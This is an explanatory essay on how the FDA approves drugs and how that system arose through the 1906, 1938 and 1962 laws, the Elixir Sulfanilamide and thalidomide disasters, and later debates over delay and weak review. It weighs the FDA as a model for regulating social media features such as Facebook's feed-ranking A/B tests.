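# The US Food and Drug Administration as a precedent for overseeing social media and other technology products

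## What the FDA does with a new drug, and what a platform does with a new feature

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the federal agency that decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States. It also regulates food, including infant formula and bottled water, as well as vaccines, blood products, cosmetics, tobacco, veterinary products, electronics that give off radiation, and medical devices as simple as a tongue depressor. *Safer Solutions*, a newsletter from the think tank R Street Institute, estimates that about 20 cents of every dollar Americans spend goes to products the agency regulates.

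No US agency reviews new social media features the way the FDA reviews new drugs. Facebook, whose methods are the best known because so many of its documents have leaked, tests hundreds of changes a day on its users and decides for itself which to keep. Some researchers, lawmakers and people suing these companies want platforms to measure what their products do to users and submit the results to outsiders, and several cite the FDA as a model.

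### One agency, several tests

A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective for a particular use. Every drug harms some of the people who take it, so the FDA treats a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions on the label, according to *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for drug companies.

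The FDA applies different tests to other products. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI policy, the agency sorts medical devices, including some AI software, by risk and examines the riskier ones more closely. Tobacco is an exception, since no company could show that a cigarette is safe and effective. According to the FDA's *What We Do*, the agency's job with tobacco is to protect the public health and "to reduce tobacco use by minors". People often use "FDA-approved" loosely for all these kinds of oversight, but the term has a narrow meaning, and most of them are thinking of the pathway for new drugs.

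### A painkiller on its way to the pharmacy

Federal law bars a company from shipping a new drug across state lines until the FDA has approved an application to market it. Suzetrigine, a painkiller that Vertex Pharmaceuticals sells as Journavx, recently went through this process. Much of its appeal is that it is not an opioid. It blocks a sodium channel that nerves outside the brain and spinal cord use to transmit pain signals.

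Most candidate drugs never reach trials in people. The FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study, describes a process that starts with tens of thousands of compounds. Researchers test them first in the laboratory and then in animals, and drop those that look dangerous or useless. This typically takes three to six years. Trials in people take another six or seven years, and the agency's review takes six to twelve months.

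Before the first person takes a dose, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application. It contains the animal results, a description of how the company makes the drug, and the protocol, or written plan of the study. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also approve the study. According to the FDA's patient guide *Step 3*, the agency has 30 days to respond. It rarely imposes a "clinical hold", but it can do so if, for example, the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk or the materials they receive are misleading.

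Trials then run in three phases. Phase 1 takes 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. Researchers want to know how much of the drug the body can tolerate and what the body does with it. *Suzetrigine, a NaV1.8 Inhibitor as a Novel Approach for Pain Therapy*, for example, reviews a study in which healthy volunteers took suzetrigine with and without the heartburn medicine omeprazole, so that researchers could see whether omeprazole changed how the body handled suzetrigine.

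Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred people who have the condition. For suzetrigine, it consisted of controlled trials in 303 patients who had just had a tummy tuck and 274 who had just had a bunion operation. A controlled trial compares people who get a product with similar people who do not, and the groups are usually assigned at random. Here the researchers randomly assigned patients to different doses of suzetrigine, to a tablet that combines the opioid hydrocodone with acetaminophen (paracetamol), or to a placebo, a dummy treatment. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who had what. Surgical pain fades by itself, so without the placebo group nobody could tell the drug's effect from ordinary healing.

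A trial also needs an endpoint, the outcome the researchers set out to measure. The agency prefers endpoints that reflect how a patient feels, functions or survives. It sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement such as tumour size, if there is good evidence that it predicts the outcome that matters. *Beyond Opioids*, a review of the suzetrigine trials, describes how patients rated their pain 19 times over 48 hours and the researchers weighted and added up the ratings to get a single score. Only the highest dose beat placebo on that score after both operations, and it went forward.

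In Phase 3, a company tries to prove that its drug works, usually with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Vertex ran two such trials of suzetrigine, with 1,118 tummy-tuck patients and 1,073 bunion patients. The drug beat placebo by 48.4 points in one and 29.3 in the other, according to *Suzetrigine*, another review. Averaged over 48 hours, those differences are roughly one point and a little over half a point on a 0-to-10 pain scale. The drug did not prove better than the opioid tablet in either trial, but a company only has to show that its drug works, not that it beats the drugs already on sale.

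In a further study, 256 people with various kinds of acute pain took suzetrigine, and about 83% rated the relief good or excellent. This proves little about whether the drug works, because the study had no comparison group and many would have felt better anyway. The FDA counted the study only as supporting evidence on safety.

Most drugs do not get this far. The agency roughly estimates that 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass Phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing pass all three phases.

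A company whose drug has made it this far files a New Drug Application, which must include every study and analysis, from animal work to trials. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Staff physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists then each review part of it, while inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. For hard questions, the agency may call a public meeting of an advisory committee of outside experts. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a senior official makes the decision. The agency aims to finish its review in ten months for an ordinary drug and six for one that promises a major advance. Suzetrigine was on the faster track. Its review began in July 2024 and it was approved on 30 January 2025, according to The Rheumatologist, a trade magazine.

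Suzetrigine had two successful Phase 3 trials, and the FDA's guide for patients still describes two as the requirement. But since February 2026 the agency's default has been one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a related disease, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The change partly brought policy into line with existing practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, counted the studies supporting each new drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number was one.

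The FDA approves a drug for a specific use, called an indication. For suzetrigine, the indication is moderate to severe acute pain in adults. The label lists the approved use, the dose, the known risks and precautions such as avoiding grapefruit. Researchers have also tested the drug for nerve pain from diabetes, but Vertex may not advertise it for that use unless the FDA approves it.

The FDA continues to monitor a drug after it goes on sale. The main evidence on suzetrigine's safety came from 874 trial participants, probably too few to reveal a harm that affects one patient in ten thousand. So the FDA collects reports of adverse events, which are harms that occur while someone is using a product, whether or not the product caused them. A patient who faints after taking Journavx has had an adverse event, even if the surgery caused the fainting. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected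 reactions within 15 days, and doctors and patients can also send in reports. Under the rules in the FDA's *Step 5*, a company that wants to change an approved drug's formula, strength or label must also get the agency's consent by filing a supplement to its application. In a 2026 letter about the ninth supplement for Journavx, the FDA reminded the company of its continuing duty to report.

### A new way of ranking a feed

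Facebook's News Feed is a list of posts ordered by software. In January 2018 Adam Mosseri (2018), who then ran News Feed, announced a change to that order in *Bringing People Closer Together*. He wrote that the software already used signals such as how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. It would now also predict which posts a person would want to interact with, and give priority to those that start conversations. Engagement is the industry's word for user activity on a platform that the company can count, such as reactions, comments, shares, visits and time spent.

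"Meaningful social interactions" became a number inside the company, MSI, and teams watched it when they tested later changes.

Platforms usually run an A/B test before launching a new feature. Engineers build a second version of the product, and software shows it to randomly chosen users while a similar group keeps the current one. The team then compares the two groups on a dashboard of metrics, such as how often people comment, come back or report bullying. Facebook wrote in an old post on its engineering blog that it ran hundreds of tests a day, most of them on random samples. If a feature needs a user's friends to have it too, the company may launch it to a whole country instead. It releases successful changes gradually and drops many of the others.

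*How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* (Lubin and Iyer, 2023) describes one such test, which is partly public through leaked documents. Nathaniel Lubin once directed digital strategy at the White House, Ravi Iyer spent over four years at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and they have been involved in hundreds of product experiments. In 2021, a Facebook team studying how inflammatory posts spread in countries at risk of violence compared three ways of reducing the influence of reshared posts. The company already had evidence that all three reduced misinformation, one of them by 7 to 12% on health and civic topics. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, along with "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions", where a session is roughly one visit.

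The full results of that test have never become public. Facebook eventually gave reshares less weight in MSI, and none for political content. Bullying, misinformation, graphic content and angry reactions then measurably fell.

Product teams can hardly avoid growth metrics, which appear in almost every test and feed into company goals and revenue. Tests can also include measures of harm, and then company employees have to decide whether reducing harm is worth losing some growth. Lubin and Iyer quote a case in which a safer product meant users "logging onto the platform .18% less".

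Platforms don't have to show outsiders their A/B test results, either before or after launching a feature. When Lubin and Iyer were writing in July 2023, the public knew of such results only from leaks and from what companies chose to release, and none of the transparency bills they discussed was aimed at A/B tests. They think most long-standing users have probably been in one of these experiments, perhaps without knowing it.

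An A/B test is a controlled trial, though it can miss slow effects and effects that pass from one user to another. Like a drug trial, it assigns people to groups at random and uses a comparison group to show what would have happened anyway. The two differ in who controls the experiment. A drug company agrees on endpoints with FDA staff, submits its unfavorable studies along with the favorable ones, and waits for the agency's decision. Facebook chose its own metrics, kept the results, and made the decision itself.

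### Approval before release, and measurement with outside review

People who want platforms to face "something like the FDA" may be asking for either of two quite different rules.

Under premarket approval, a company could not release a product until a regulator had reviewed evidence about it and approved it. Apple and Google already run a private version of this for software, checking apps before admitting them to their stores. The AI Now Institute objects that their process is opaque and that the two companies are not accountable to voters.

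Lubin and Iyer propose required measurement with outside review, which would still let the company decide whether to launch a feature. A large platform would record what each experiment changed and which metrics moved, and the law could make some metrics, such as bullying, compulsory. The platform would also document how the results affected its decisions, regularly open its records to approved reviewers, and publish results on a schedule slow enough that competitors learn little from them. The plan allows third-party review by independent researchers or review by federal agency officials. Review by officials would be closer to what FDA staff do with a drug application, except that the officials could not refuse permission to launch.

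Premarket approval and required measurement would have affected Facebook's handling of reshared posts very differently. Under premarket approval, the company would have needed a regulator's consent for the 2018 ranking change and again to reduce the weight of reshares later, much as Vertex must file a supplement to change its label. If the regulator took as long as the FDA takes to review a new drug, users would have waited six months or more for a feed with less bullying. Under required measurement, Facebook could have made both changes whenever it chose. Reviewers would have had the figures on bullying and misinformation without a leak, but no power to block either change.

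The FDA requires evidence before it approves a drug, and it requires companies to keep reporting once the drug is on sale. An argument for copying one of these rules does not automatically support copying the other. If a platform runs hundreds of tests a day, a regulator would struggle to approve each change in advance. Requiring disclosure would be much easier, since the company already has the results on its dashboards.

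## How approval before sale began, and what it costs

In 1906 an American company could sell almost any medicine without asking permission, and the government could do little except prosecute the company afterwards if the label was false. Since 1962 a company has needed the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug. Most of the change came from three laws and two drug disasters, and each law moved some of the burden of proof from the government to the seller. Many economists think the last law kept more good drugs from patients than it should have. Other critics say FDA review stops too few bad drugs.

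### Policing the label

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 made it an offence to ship adulterated or misbranded drugs across state lines. A drug was misbranded if its package carried a false statement, if it imitated another drug, or if the label failed to disclose alcohol, morphine, cocaine, heroin or one of a few other listed substances. Otherwise the label could stay blank, and companies did not have to test their drugs.

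Enforcement went to the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the FDA. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, the bureau's chief, Harvey Wiley, thought his chemists would find violations by testing products and explain them to the companies, which would then correct them.

When a company refused, the government had to go to court to punish the seller or condemn the goods, and the burden of proof was entirely on the government. The 1906 Act did not ban harmful drugs, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, a history by David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first version of the 1938 law. A lethal medicine was legal if it matched its stated strength and carried no false label.

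The Supreme Court soon made the label rule narrower. A Missouri seller had shipped "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" to Washington, D.C., and the indictment alleged that he knew it did not work. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the Court held that the Act did not apply to him. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that Congress had aimed at false statements about what a medicine is, such as its ingredients or place of origin, because every specific example in the statute was a statement of that kind. Because the Act also punished honest mistakes, Holmes thought it natural to hold sellers responsible for what was in their bottles, but unlikely that Congress meant to make them liable for "mistaken praise". He added that Congress had given the first decision on misbranding to chemists, who could analyse a tablet but had no special knowledge of whether it cured anyone.

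Three justices dissented. Charles Evans Hughes, writing for them, granted that doctors disagree about many treatments, but argued that some claims to cure disease are plain lies and that the Act covered those.

Congress partly reversed the ruling in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned "false and fraudulent" claims of curative effect. Because of the word "fraudulent", the government now had to prove both that a remedy did not work and that its seller meant to deceive. Under this standard, it lost its case against the producer of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold for diabetes. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took it in place of insulin would die.

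By the 1930s the FDA had collected enough such cases for an exhibition, which a reporter named the "Chamber of Horrors". According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, it included Banbar as well as an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and an inhaler sold as a cure for tuberculosis, all of which were legal.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

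Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked well against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as an antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and in September the company sent out 633 shipments.

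Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. Patients, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks before they died. Cavers wrote soon afterwards that at least 73 people, and perhaps more than 90, had died. Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives a later count of 105 deaths, 71 of them adults.

Massengill's first telegrams to druggists and doctors asked for the product back but did not mention that it could kill. At the FDA's insistence, the company sent a second, stronger set. The FDA then assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They went through thousands of sales slips, found one bottle on a patient's grave, and tracked down 200 salesmen, one of whom gave up his distribution list only after Texas authorities jailed him. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons Massengill had made.

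The FDA had almost no legal basis for seizing Elixir Sulfanilamide, because selling an untested poison as medicine was not an offence. But an "elixir" is by definition a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the agency could seize it as misbranded. Had Massengill called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained that he had to rely on "a technical and trivial charge". Watkins, the company's chemist, killed himself. Its owner said he felt no responsibility, since there had been no error in manufacture and he was meeting a legitimate demand from doctors.

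The case for testing before sale is rarely as clear as it was here. A few animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger, and either would have cost Massengill very little.

### The 1938 Act and its sixty-day clock

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, closed most of the old gaps. The government no longer had to prove fraud to stop a false cure claim, and it could act against a drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed. Most of the provisions still left the government to catch bad products after they had gone on sale, but section 505, on new drugs, was an exception.

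Section 505 of the Act (reproduced in Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018) barred companies from shipping a new drug without an application in effect. The application had to contain full reports of the company's safety tests, a list of ingredients, a description of the manufacturing, samples if the government asked for them, and the proposed label. The government could refuse the application if the tests showed the drug to be unsafe. Because it could also refuse if the tests were inadequate or left the question open, a company could no longer benefit from not knowing whether its drug was safe, as Massengill had.

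The government, however, still had to act to prevent a sale. An application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing, and the company could then start selling. Officials could extend the wait to 180 days by writing to the company, and they could refuse the application after offering a hearing.

The FDA's own history and many later accounts describe the 1938 system as premarket approval, but it was a waiting period during which the government could object. Congress had come close to requiring approval. Late in 1937 Senator Royal Copeland, a physician from New York, introduced a bill under which a company would have needed a notice from the government finding that its drug was "not unsafe for use". According to Cavers, the Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, but a House version by Representative Virgil Chapman went into the final law. For the next 24 years, a company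 could file its evidence, wait a fixed time, and sell its drug unless an official objected. Rules for another industry could work the same way, as a third option alongside approval and required measurement.

A system like that depends on whether officials read the file before time runs out.

### Thalidomide and the affirmative yes

The German company Chemie Grünenthal developed the sedative thalidomide, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, were born with severe deformities, often with hands or feet attached almost directly to the trunk.

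The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. If she did nothing for sixty days, Merrell could start selling the drug. She thought the evidence was poor. Much of it was anecdotes and testimonials from doctors on the company's payroll, and although rats had survived very large doses, nobody had checked whether rats absorbed the drug. She told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which stopped the sixty-day clock, and did so again each time the company resubmitted it. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that reported nerve damage in long-term users, and she began to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects. Merrell withdrew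 its application in March 1962.

Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer for thalidomide, never formally refused to approve it, though the AI Now Institute, like many others, writes of the FDA's "refusal to approve the drug". She kept asking the manufacturer questions until reports from abroad linked the drug to birth defects.

In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, an attack on the FDA, Charles Hooper and Henderson (2024), a drug-industry consultant and an economist, argue that Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who delayed thalidomide, had no particular reason to suspect birth defects, and that the agency would probably have approved the drug eventually. They also quote two drug researchers who think that even the stricter testing rules of 1962 would have missed the danger, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed it. These are strong points. On this account, the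 delay spared American babies because it gave time for the harm to be discovered in other countries. Hooper and Henderson also claim that Kelsey delayed only because she had lost some of the papers from Merrell, the company seeking approval. Their source is a man who says he worked with her at a drug company after she left the FDA. Kelsey retired from the FDA in 2005, at 90, so she is unlikely to have taken that later job, and the story deserves no weight.

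In October 1962 Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, often called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments after their sponsors. The new law required a company to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also required the government to approve a new drug before the company could ship it, whereas previously the company could go ahead if the government did not object. The government had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing. If officials missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market.

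Hooper and Henderson call the 1962 law a non sequitur, because thalidomide did relieve nausea and anxiety and its problem was safety, which the 1938 Act already covered. They are partly right, but they overlook the provisions that bore directly on what happened in America. While Kelsey was asking questions, Merrell had given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, who often did not know the drug was experimental. The 1938 Act allowed this because it exempted drugs that qualified experts were investigating. Hooper and Henderson count 12 American victims, and other counts run to 17. The 1962 law allowed the FDA to demand animal test results before any trial in people. It also required sponsors to have investigators tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, though doctors could skip this if they judged it against a patient's interests.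 Companies had to keep records and report what they learned after approval. The head of the department could suspend an approval immediately if a drug posed an imminent hazard, whereas the 1938 Act had entitled the company to a hearing first.

### Whether disasters make laws

The AI Now Institute tells the FDA's history as a series of public scandals, each followed by a law. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act, opens by noting that this account has become common among scholars of regulation. This pattern matters for social media because people who want new platform rules often assume the next scandal will bring them.

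In all three cases, Congress was already considering bills before the public outcry that helped pass them. The government's brief in the Johnson case cites committee reports on food and drug bills from 1902 and 1904, before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of the meat-packing industry and helped pass the 1906 Act. A bill to replace that Act had been in Congress for more than four years when the first patients took Elixir Sulfanilamide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was stalled until thalidomide became front-page news in the summer of 1962. Hooper and Henderson write that President John F. Kennedy went from opposing the bill to calling it too weak within a few weeks.

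Many other disasters had not led to a law. In his statement on the Elixir, Campbell reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had already killed and blinded people and was still doing so, and that cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. Eyelash dye had blinded or injured women, and their story was on display in Washington, but this had not led to a law either.

Cavers, who followed the 1938 bill closely, thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass. The fight was over how weak it would be. Newspapers and magazines, which earned part of their income from drug advertising, barely covered it. He found only one front-page mention in the *New York Times* in five years, about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The Elixir deaths led Congress to add one section, on new drugs, which none of the earlier bills had contained. Cavers thought it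 quite possible that the disaster would have happened even if Congress had already passed one of those bills, since they would have made it easier for the FDA to seize the Elixir but would not have required Massengill to test it.

The deaths changed little on the other disputed points. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, supporters lost their long fight to give the FDA control over drug advertising, which went to the Federal Trade Commission instead. The last dispute was over apples, whose growers feared limits on insecticide residue. They persuaded a House committee to let any of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. The Secretary of Agriculture wrote that he would rather keep the 1906 law than accept the bill with that clause. The House passed the bill anyway, and negotiators from the two chambers had to soften the clause.

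So a disaster can get a stalled bill moving and add a new clause to it, but much of what passes is what people had already drafted. That is why thalidomide, a safety disaster, led to a rule about effectiveness. Kefauver had also wanted shorter patents and lower prices, but Congress dropped those. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, FDA officials were also skilled at using such openings to expand their powers. Law and Libecap's *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, an economic study of the 1906 Act, treats the public interest as only one of three competing explanations for the growth of federal regulation in that period.

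### Counting the drugs that never arrived

Warnings that requiring approval before sale could keep useful drugs from patients are as old as the requirement. James Hoge wrote *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* before most of the 1938 Act took effect. He was counsel to the trade association of patent-medicine makers and had drafted a rival bill, but he accepted the purpose of the new-drug section. He worried about how officials would judge safety, which is relative. Ordinary sulfanilamide harmed some patients while saving many others, and an official who looked only at the patients it harmed might have kept it off the market. Hoge argued that a wrong refusal could delay a useful drug indefinitely, even if the FDA later corrected it, and would discourage companies from trying again.

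Sam Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure the effect of the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 41 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) a year in the decade or so before the amendments, and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a statistical model of the years up to 1962, in which the number of new drugs depended mainly on the recent size of the prescription market, and used it to predict later years. The model predicted roughly the old rate, and actual introductions were 61% below the prediction.

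A fall in the number of new drugs might be good news if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that, if so, the drugs approved after 1962 should have been better on average, and doctors' prescribing should have reflected this once they had tried them. He found little sign of this. The law seemed to him to have cut good and bad drugs alike, as a quota would. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug spending.

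Critics disputed both his estimate of how many new drugs the law had prevented and his estimate of the loss to patients. The number of new drugs peaked around 1959 and was already falling when Congress acted, so a model fitted to the post-war boom in antibiotics, tranquillisers and hormones may have predicted too many for the 1960s. The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, told Congress in 1974 that important new drugs were arriving as often as before and that the decline was among minor ones. In a published comment in 1975, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed the calculation of the loss to patients. It uses doctors' later prescribing to measure a drug's worth, but the law existed partly because doctors found that hard to judge.

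Britain offered a better comparison, since it had the same science and many of the same companies. After thalidomide, the British set up a committee that reviewed new drugs for safety under a voluntary scheme, but they did not require proof of effectiveness for the rest of the 1960s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), compared how many new drugs each country's industry produced relative to its research spending. Between the start and the end of the 1960s, the American figure fell about sixfold and the British figure about threefold. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as the British one, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That effect is large but much smaller than Peltzman's method implies, because much of the decline came from something both countries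 shared.

Hooper and Henderson assume the 61% still holds, and suggest that patients today may have about 60% fewer good new drugs than they should. Peltzman's data end around 1970, so they don't support a claim about patients today. Hooper and Henderson also cite estimates that the cost of developing one approved drug rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion by the early 2010s, in constant dollars. A law passed in 1962 cannot by itself explain a fourteenfold increase that began in the 1970s.

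### The drug lag

In a 1973 comparison, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell listed the drugs introduced in Britain or the United States from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Drugs that reached both countries had usually reached Britain first. People began to speak of a "drug lag".

Wardell pointed to beta-blockers, heart drugs that British doctors used much more widely than American doctors did, and estimated that one of them, practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Within a few years, British doctors found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. But Wardell was right about the class. Trials later showed that other beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack, and the FDA approved one for that use only in 1981. The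 FDA's delay spared some Americans injury but almost certainly let more die.

A drug's absence from the American market in Wardell's counts does not prove that the FDA kept it out, since its maker may never have applied for approval. Having more medicines available also does not necessarily mean better health.

The lag has since reversed. In *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics*, Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA's median total review time from 2001 to 2010 was 322 days, against 366 for the European agency and 393 for Canada's. About 64% of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe reached Americans first. The 1962 requirement was still in force, so a large part of the old delay must have come from slow FDA reviews. These commonly took more than two years in the 1980s, and became faster after Congress let the agency charge companies fees in 1992 and hire more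 reviewers.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, by Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2005), used that change to estimate the value of faster review. The paper estimated how much earlier drugs reached patients because of the fee law, and valued the earlier access partly by what people spent on the drugs. The gain was equivalent to between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, the paper took the drugs that companies submitted in the first decade under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons, and attributed all the damage they caused to faster review. This deliberately pessimistic estimate was about 56,000 years of life lost.

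By that calculation, faster review was clearly worth it. But it addresses only how fast the FDA should review drugs, not whether it should review them at all. It also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale, which was considerable for opioids.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a drug it should have stopped, or hold back a drug it should have approved. To compare these errors, suppose a disease kills many people, and a new drug would save 2,000 of them a year if it works. If it doesn't work, its side effects will kill 500 people a year for three years before doctors notice. The FDA can approve the drug now or demand another trial that takes two years and always shows correctly whether the drug works.

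If the drug works, waiting two years would lead to 4,000 deaths. If it doesn't, approving it now would lead to 1,500. If the evidence so far suggests a 60% chance that it works, the expected number of deaths is 2,400 from waiting (60% of 4,000) and 600 from approving it now (40% of 1,500), so the FDA should approve it. The same is true at any chance above about 27%, where the expected deaths are equal.

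The answer changes quickly with the numbers:

| Invented case | Lives lost by waiting, if the drug works | Lives lost by approving now, if it doesn't | Approve now if the chance that it works is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly disease, harm found after 3 years | 4,000 | 1,500 | 27% |
| Deadly disease, harm found after 10 years | 4,000 | 5,000 | 56% |
| Mild disease, where the drug saves 50 lives a year, harm found after 3 years | 100 | 1,500 | 94% |

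The second row shows how monitoring after sale affects the approval decision. When doctors are slow to notice harm, a wrong approval does more damage, so the regulator has reason to be stricter before sale.

The table also helps separate the two rules proposed for platforms, approval and required measurement with outside review. Under the second rule, a platform may launch a feature at once but must report the results, so delay causes no loss. The risk, shown in the next column, depends on how long a harmful feature runs before somebody notices and can make the company act.

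Trial designers conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what that figure should be for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases to do the least total harm to patients. They weighed the harm of giving people a useless drug with side effects against the harm of withholding one that works, using public estimates of how much death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, the best threshold was 24 to 28%, roughly ten times the conventional figure. For prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, it was 1.2 to 1.5%, stricter than the convention.

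The model assumes that each drug starts with an even chance of working, and it assigns a number to how bad side effects are compared with the disease. Changing either assumption could change the thresholds. The ranking of diseases is more robust than any single figure, and it suggests that the FDA's usual standard is too strict for some drugs and too lenient for others.

Officials also face more pressure over approving a bad drug than over delaying a good one. Victims of a bad approval can be identified, and they or their families appear before congressional committees. People who die while a good drug is under review usually don't know it exists. Hooper and Henderson point out that a regulator whose only aim was to avoid approving dangerous drugs could achieve it by delaying every approval forever. Kelsey deserved the medal she received from President Kennedy, but officials don't get similar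 recognition for approving a heart drug two years sooner.

Hooper and Henderson conclude that the FDA should check safety and stop requiring proof of effectiveness. They argue that doctors and patients find out for themselves whether a drug helps, and that more than one in five outpatient prescriptions in the United States is already for a use the FDA has not approved. But they concede that when a patient gets better after taking a drug, nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible. This undermines much of their argument, because a doctor could prescribe a useless drug for years without finding out. Their evidence about speed and cost is stronger, but someone who accepts it could still want trials of effectiveness.

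### Harmful drugs that pass review

Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor, makes the opposite complaint in *The Fall of FDA Review* (2023), that review has weakened and now lets harmful products through. If he is right, weak review is a bigger problem than the one the economists have been measuring.

The history of OxyContin is the strongest evidence for this view. The FDA approved the drug, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone made by Purdue Pharma, in December 1995. The approved label said that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug, though no trial had tested this. Sales representatives used the claim to reassure doctors, but users soon discovered that they could crush the tablet and get the whole dose at once. The FDA had the sentence removed from the label in 2001. By then OxyContin was one of the best-selling painkillers in the country,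 and many thousands of people had become addicted to it. Philipson and his colleagues' estimate of 56,000 lost years of life excludes the deaths OxyContin caused, because the drug was still on sale when they wrote.

OxyContin's trials correctly showed that it relieves pain. Its approval did not rest on a lucky trial result, so a longer review or a tighter statistical threshold would not necessarily have prevented the harm. The harm came from uses that nobody had required Purdue to study, such as crushing the tablets or taking them for years, and from a claim that officials allowed on the label without evidence. A regulator that asks a narrow question can get the right answer and still approve a dangerous product, and the company can then cite the approval to anyone who doubts the product.

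In 2007 a Purdue affiliate and three executives pleaded guilty in federal court to misbranding, an offence Congress had created in 1906. The company had told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive and less open to abuse than other opioids.

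## How the controlled trial became the standard of proof

Since 1962 a drug company has had to show that its product works. Congress required "substantial evidence" rather than leaving the judgment to doctors, who had always decided for themselves which medicines helped. It defined this evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, good enough for such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA did not spell out this standard until 1969, and companies challenged its rules all the way to the Supreme Court.

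### From testimonials to experiments

In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), Judge Latchum of the federal court in Delaware reviewed the Senate hearings behind the phrase "substantial evidence". Charles May, a professor of pediatrics, had told the senators that doctors believed in leeches for hundreds of years, and that a collection of impressions does not add up to the truth. Louis Goodman, co-author of a leading pharmacology textbook, complained of the "welter of anecdotal case reports" that even the best companies sent to the FDA. The industry did not oppose the principle, and Eugene Beesley, president of Eli Lilly and chairman of the manufacturers' association, supported requiring companies to submit substantial evidence that a drug works.

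The Senate committee considered requiring that most experts accept a claim, but dropped the idea because experts often disagree about drugs. Under the test it chose, a drug can pass even if most specialists doubt it, as long as the company has well-controlled investigations on which qualified experts could fairly rely. Without such investigations, even widespread agreement among doctors is not enough. The manufacturers later argued that the phrase allowed any drug that a substantial number of experts believed was effective, but Latchum rejected this reading.

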